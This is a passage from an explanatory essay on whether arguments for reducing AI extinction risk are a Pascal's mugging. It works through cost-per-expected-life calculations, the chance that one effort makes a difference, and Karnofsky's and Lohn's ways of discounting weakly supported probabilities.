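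The answer can also depend on how someone divides a risk over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* points out that a one-in-100 risk per century is a one-in-5.2-billion risk per minute. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of extinction in any minute is about one in 11 billion.

The same problem arises with everyday precautions. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that a pedestrian in Britain who crosses a road without looking has about an eight in a million chance of serious injury. A person who ignored every chance below one in 100,000 would never look, and if she crossed once a day for 70 years, her total risk would be about 18%. It seems better to judge the habit as a whole than each crossing separately. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes the same point about seatbelts. People wear them to lower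 a risk that adds up over a lifetime, so the habit doesn't show that a single one-in-a-million chance justifies large sacrifices.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are also relevant to Monton's policy of ignoring only minute probabilities. Someone who follows that policy must care whether the probability is minute, so a credible estimate of 0.38% would matter to her. But the estimate doesn't address the complaint that the defender would reach the same conclusion at any probability. If that complaint is accurate, citing a survey is *ignoratio elenchi*, a reply that misses the point at issue.

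### Counting only the people now alive

A defender can test whether her argument depends on swamping by counting only people now alive. Suppose that AI has a 0.38% chance of killing all eight billion of them, and that spending $1 billion would remove a thousandth of that risk. The risk is about 30 million expected deaths, so the spending would save about 30,000 expected lives, at roughly $33,000 each. The thousandth is a figure invented for this calculation.

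The table repeats the calculation for lower probabilities, and then with the ten quadrillion future people from Balfour's story about the pub.

| Probability of extinction | Cost per expected life, people now alive | Cost per expected life, with ten quadrillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about $33,000 | about 3 cents |
| 1 in a million | $125 million | $100 |
| 1 in a billion | $125 billion | $100,000 |

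As a rough standard, American regulators value preventing one death at around $10 million. If only living people count, the spending easily meets this standard at a probability of 0.38%, breaks even at about one in 80,000, and fails at one in a million. The result depends on the probability, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has a reason to ask what the probability is. If future people count too, the spending would still meet the standard at one in 100 billion. A defender who counts future people therefore can't say that her case depends on the probability being 0.38% rather than millions of times smaller.

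To pass this test, she needs only a case that holds without counting future people, even if she thinks they matter. She can then avoid the dispute about fanaticism. Price's low threshold for taking a risk seriously doesn't pass automatically, because the threshold falls as the stakes rise.

Narayanan and Kapoor run a similar test. They observe that even without counting future generations, billions of lives are at stake, so a 1% risk would justify drastic policies, such as raising spending on AI safety by orders of magnitude or stopping AI development. They say that because so much follows from the 1%, it is vital to notice that no sound method produced it. They don't call the calculation a mugging, so their objection here is to the estimate's credibility. Repeating the 1% to them would beg the question unless the defender could give a reason to believe it.

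### The chance of making a difference

The figure of 30,000 lives is an average. The spending has about a 1 in 260,000 chance of saving eight billion people, and otherwise it saves nobody. This difference-making probability, the chance that the action itself prevents the catastrophe, can be tiny even when the chance of catastrophe is high.

Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026) illustrates the point with a story. God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he can do this, but he reminds you that the fate of ten bajillion people depends on the coin. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be,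 because the probability of hell is 50%.

That answer is no reason to hand over your wallet, because the 50% is the chance of disaster if you do nothing. It would be the same if the stranger had never spoken. Someone who worries that she is being mugged into a career in AI safety gets the same kind of answer when she is told that the probability of catastrophe is 5%. Even if the 5% is accurate, it doesn't address her worry.

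Thornley thinks AI safety is not a mugging because an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough, given that the outcome is still so unsettled and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is weak as it stands. A message can reach a president through a chain of acquaintances, but that leaves open how likely the president is to act on it and how likely the action is to work. Wiblin also relied on guesses for his estimate of 6 in 100,000 for one member of a research team, but he at least gave a figure for each step.

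The cost per life depends as much on this chance as on the probability of catastrophe. The next table keeps the risk at 0.38%, counts only people now alive, and varies the invented share of the risk that $1 billion removes.

| Share of the risk removed (invented) | Chance that the spending prevents extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | about 1 in 2,600 | 3 million | $330 |
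| A hundredth | about 1 in 26,000 | 300,000 | $3,300 |
| A thousandth | about 1 in 260,000 | 30,000 | $33,000 |
| A millionth | about 1 in 260 million | 30 | $33 million |
| A billionth | about 1 in 260 billion | 0.03 | $33 billion |

Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that one charity prevented a young child's death for every $3,710 it spent on malaria nets. To match that, the AI spending would have to remove nearly a hundredth of the risk. To meet the regulators' standard of $10 million per life, it would have to remove only about one part in 300,000. A person who says that AI safety is "worth it" may have either standard in mind. We can't tell from the surveys of catastrophe risk which row of the table is right, because respondents estimated how likely a catastrophe was, not how much a billion dollars would reduce the chance.

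Readers of Thornley's post replied that people who cite high estimates are usually discussing what governments should do. If the danger is real, it isn't far-fetched that the world as a whole could reduce it. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated in a discussion of policy. But he had mostly heard the estimates cited in reply to individuals. That reply assumes that if the risk is high, an individual has a good chance of personally averting it, which is too doubtful to leave unstated.

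One reader pointed out that small contributions can add up, and gave a version of the Pascal case in which a vast number of people each give up a wallet and everyone is then certain to go to heaven. Similarly, suppose 10,000 people could together lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. The average contribution is one in a million, but if they all declined to help because of that, they would give up a one-in-100 chance of preventing catastrophe. The same holds for votes in a large election.

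Contributions don't always add up like this. If the stranger in the alley is a fraud, handing over a million wallets achieves no more than handing over one, because every payment depends on the same false claim. A voter knows that enough votes will decide the election, but someone joining a field of research needs some reason to think that enough research would solve the problem. To answer the worry about small contributions, a defender needs evidence about what the whole effort could achieve, and a high estimate of the danger doesn't provide it. Some very worried people think the problem is so hard that present efforts will probably fail.

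Efforts to prevent a catastrophe can also cause one. Another reader noted that many people who work on AI safety think some respected projects in their field are raising the risk, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that the calculation has to include this risk. If a project has a 3 in 100,000 chance of preventing disaster and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing it, it lowers the overall risk by 1 in 100,000. If its chance of causing disaster is really 4 in 100,000, it does more harm than good, and few people could tell 2 from 4 in 100,000 by judgement alone. A higher estimate of the overall danger makes this uncertainty more important but doesn't reduce it.

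A comment under *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives an extreme example of this. Cassie has made a hundred precise and varied predictions, all correct, and now predicts that her country will explode. The only way to save it is for every adult to stamp the correct foot at the same moment, and if they choose the wrong one, the country explodes at once. A politician starts a campaign for the left foot. The danger is about as well established as a prediction can be, but nobody has any reason to join him, since stamping the left foot is as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it. Asking Cassie which foot to stamp would still be a good idea. The commenter concludes that a case is a mugging because the danger is unactionable, not merely because it is unlikely.

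Forecasts may also include the effects of some precautions, which are hard to separate out for AI. The reader who raised this problem in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI with climate change, where researchers can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions and then measure policies against it. Companies, by contrast, make AI systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader thinks this makes probabilities of AI catastrophe entirely useless. That seems too strong, since a forecaster could compare two particular policies. But nobody can work out the effect of a policy from the 0.38% alone.

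### Probabilities with little evidence behind them

An insurer and a worried guesser might both give some disaster a 0.38% chance. In an expected-value calculation, the two figures count the same. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that this is unsatisfactory, and that a person who is less sure of the reasoning behind an action should be more hesitant to take it. An objector who agrees can accept 0.38% as the best available guess and still say that it isn't a robust probability, and that people should handle it differently from one that is.

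Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the best-known version of this view in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He had met many people who thought charities working to prevent extinction must be the best to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. He compared this reasoning to preferring a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A website that ranks beers avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's total, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. With the same adjustment, the new restaurant would score about 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

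He then applies the same idea to estimates of how much good an action would do. From experience, a person has some expectation about the value of her actions. Suppose it follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now tells her that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. Combining the estimate with her expectation, and giving each a weight that reflects how precise it is, she should value the action at

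X / (X² + 1)

If X is 10, the action is worth about 0.1, and if X is 1,000, about 0.001. A mugger who raises his offer therefore makes it less attractive. If the estimate of 10 had an error of only 1, the action would be worth 5. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics.

This conflicts with the earlier argument that an outsider who gives the experts even a small chance of being right should end up with a probability that is far from minute. Karnofsky criticises the habit of saying that even if an estimate is 99.99% likely to be wrong, a ten-thousandth of its value is still enormous. He thinks this discount only looks cautious, because it stays the same however extravagant the claim is. In the comments he objects that *Probing the Improbable*, which Toby Ord wrote with two colleagues, uses this kind of method.

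Ord, replying in the same thread, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards what they already expect, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he denied that a bell curve, or its logarithmic version, is the right shape for Pascal's mugging. On a bell curve, an action a hundred standard deviations better than average is practically impossible, but some real actions, such as the smallpox eradication campaign, have done enormously more good than typical ones. If such actions are rare, but not as rare as a bell curve implies, extravagant claims should be discounted less than Karnofsky's formula suggests.

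The formula also assumes that the error grows with the size of the claim. That is reasonable for a mugger, who can name any prize he likes. But in the calculation of $33,000 per life, the eight billion comes from a census, and only the 0.38% and the thousandth are doubtful. An objector who follows Karnofsky has to say how far she would cut each of those two figures and why. She would then be doing an expected-value calculation with lower numbers, as Ord noted when he distinguished choosing the option with the highest expected value from working out what that value is. Her objection would be partly about the size of the figures, so the estimates would be relevant to it.

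Another survey of AI researchers wouldn't help much, since Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion only when unrelated lines of analysis support it. Evidence about how AI systems behave, or about whether a particular safety method works, would do more to make the calculation robust.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence often lacks the resolution to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this can be a good reason to treat their probabilities as zero. Similarly, when a bathroom scale reads zero under a feather, it is sensible to ignore the feather's weight. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations, and they discuss how far this would protect him from the next mugger.

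Rounding down because of poor resolution is easier to defend than ignoring every small probability, because it keeps the small probabilities that people know well. A reader of *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that if astronomers could show that a tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, we should take the figure at face value. He proposes that a probability is Pascalian only if it is both extremely small and poorly supported. An estimate of 0.38% for AI catastrophe would then be too large to be Pascalian, even if it was poorly supported. A single person's chance of preventing the catastrophe might still be Pascalian, since it is much smaller and has even less evidence behind it.

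Another way to represent weak evidence is with an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose an objector's credence in AI catastrophe runs from one in a billion to 5%, and she has $1 billion to spend. If spending it on AI safety would remove a thousandth of the risk, that would save 0.008 expected lives at the bottom of her range and 400,000 at the top. Spending it on malaria nets, at $3,710 per death prevented, would save about 270,000 lives whatever the probability of AI catastrophe, if the price held for so large a sum.

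She might decide to be cautious, but that can mean two things. If she wants the largest gain she can count on, she should buy the nets, because the AI spending might save practically nobody. If she wants the world to be as safe as possible in case the worst estimate is right, she should compare the options at 5%, where the AI spending prevents more expected deaths than the nets do. An imprecise credence therefore isn't enough reason by itself to reject the AI spending. It also doesn't justify a defender in treating the upper end of the range as the estimate.

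Lohn develops a related approach in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, his May 2026 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He thinks that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability doesn't show how much. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 1 minus the evidence against it. If someone who estimates a 25% chance of catastrophe knows everything relevant, its Plausibility is also 25%. If she is almost entirely ignorant, and her 25% comes from evidence of 0.001 for catastrophe and 0.003 against it, its Plausibility is 99.7%.

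This could matter a lot for the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38%. Lohn presumes that their confidence that a catastrophe will happen was well below that, and regrets that nobody asked them about it. Suppose a forecaster who said 0.38% considered herself half ignorant. By Lohn's formula, her evidence for extinction would be 0.19% and its Plausibility about 50%. If we replace the probability in the earlier calculation with her evidence, the cost is about $66,000 per life. If we use the Plausibility instead, it is about $250. Neither result is a proper expected value, but they differ by a factor of more than 250.

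Combining experts' estimates makes the problem worse. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe, the strength of the evidence for it, is 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain of safety, their combined Belief in catastrophe is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Averaging the original figures would give 17.5% in both cases.

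Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. He admits that the answers would still be attempts to quantify something unknowable, and that they might be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice giving. The answers would at least show whether a forecaster who says 0.38% has good evidence that AI is safe or hardly any evidence.

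Citing the 0.38% again doesn't answer an objector who wants to know this, because she has already accepted that figure as the best guess. But she also can't assume that weak evidence favours doing nothing. Lohn expects that where people know very little, the Plausibility of catastrophe may be alarmingly high, and that policymakers who see it may want to act more aggressively than they would if given a probability of 0.38%.
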